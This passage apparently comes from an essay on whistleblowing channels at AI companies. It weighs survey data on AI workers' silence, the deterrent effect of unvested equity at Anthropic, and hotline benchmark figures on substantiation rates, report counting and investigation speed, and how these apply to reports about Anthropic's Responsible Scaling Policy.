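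A published policy can solve the first person's problem, since anyone can now read Anthropic's rules without asking a colleague. The second person would be harder to reassure, because they fear the kind of treatment that investigators find hardest to prove. However, people who agree to speak to a whistleblower group may be warier than their colleagues, and the post is not specifically about Anthropic.

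In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

This is weak evidence about hotlines. The question combined safety with worries about a product's abilities or accuracy, so someone who did not challenge an exaggerated sales claim would count as silent. It also concerned meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking. An anonymous channel exists partly for people who would not speak up in a meeting, and some of the 82% might be willing to use one.

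Fear of losing equity is more plausible at Anthropic than at most companies. IBTimes UK reports that employees and other holders had stock options worth about $98 billion on June 30, 2026, after subtracting the exercise cost. About $48 billion of this came from options that holders could not yet exercise, which employees usually forfeit if they lose their jobs. Divided equally among 5,300 employees, the $48 billion would be about $9 million each. The real split is surely very uneven, but even a small fraction of that amount could make an employee hesitate to put her name on a report. Transformer made the same point about OpenAI, where most staff have no fixed term of employment and could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them.

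An anonymous survey that was open in June 2026 may provide better figures. AIWI and Coventry University invited staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take it. The questions cover which concerns staff might raise, what stops them and which channels they could use. But respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. The results could therefore show that many AI workers distrust internal channels, but not whether Anthropic's staff do.

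### Where an RSP report differs

How often investigators substantiate a report depends heavily on its subject. They substantiate 74% of reports about misused company assets, which records can often settle, but only 32% of reports about discrimination, where they usually have to judge someone's reasons. Rates for RSP reports would probably vary in a similar way. A report that a Risk Report came out late should be easy to confirm, while a report that the company wrongly decided a model was below a threshold requires judgment. An overall rate for RSP reports would mostly reflect how many of each kind staff made.

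Secondhand reports may also work differently at Anthropic. In NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, one of the two professors behind the lawsuit study writes that secondhand information is more credible than researchers used to think. Such reports could help when few people know the facts. If four people attend a meeting and one of them tells a colleague, a report from the colleague is much harder to trace than one from an attendee. But the colleague may not have clearance for the details, and could easily misremember the date or apply the wrong version of the policy.

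The findings on how companies count reports apply better to Anthropic. Organisations that record concerns from every source, including open-door conversations and emails, have a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, more than twice the median for those that track only web and telephone reports. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a company that counts only hotline reports probably misses many concerns. Anthropic's formal count also leaves out informal conversations. The company could fill this gap without discouraging questions by having leaders log the subject of each conversation but not the employee's name.

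Speed matters more at Anthropic than at most of the companies in the benchmark. Retail and health care supply the most data, and a shop can usually take the median 28 days to investigate an expenses claim without much harm. An RSP investigation could well take longer, since it may need people with both technical knowledge and clearance. Anthropic could publicly release the model within those four weeks, and a report confirmed on day 28 would then come too late to prevent the release.
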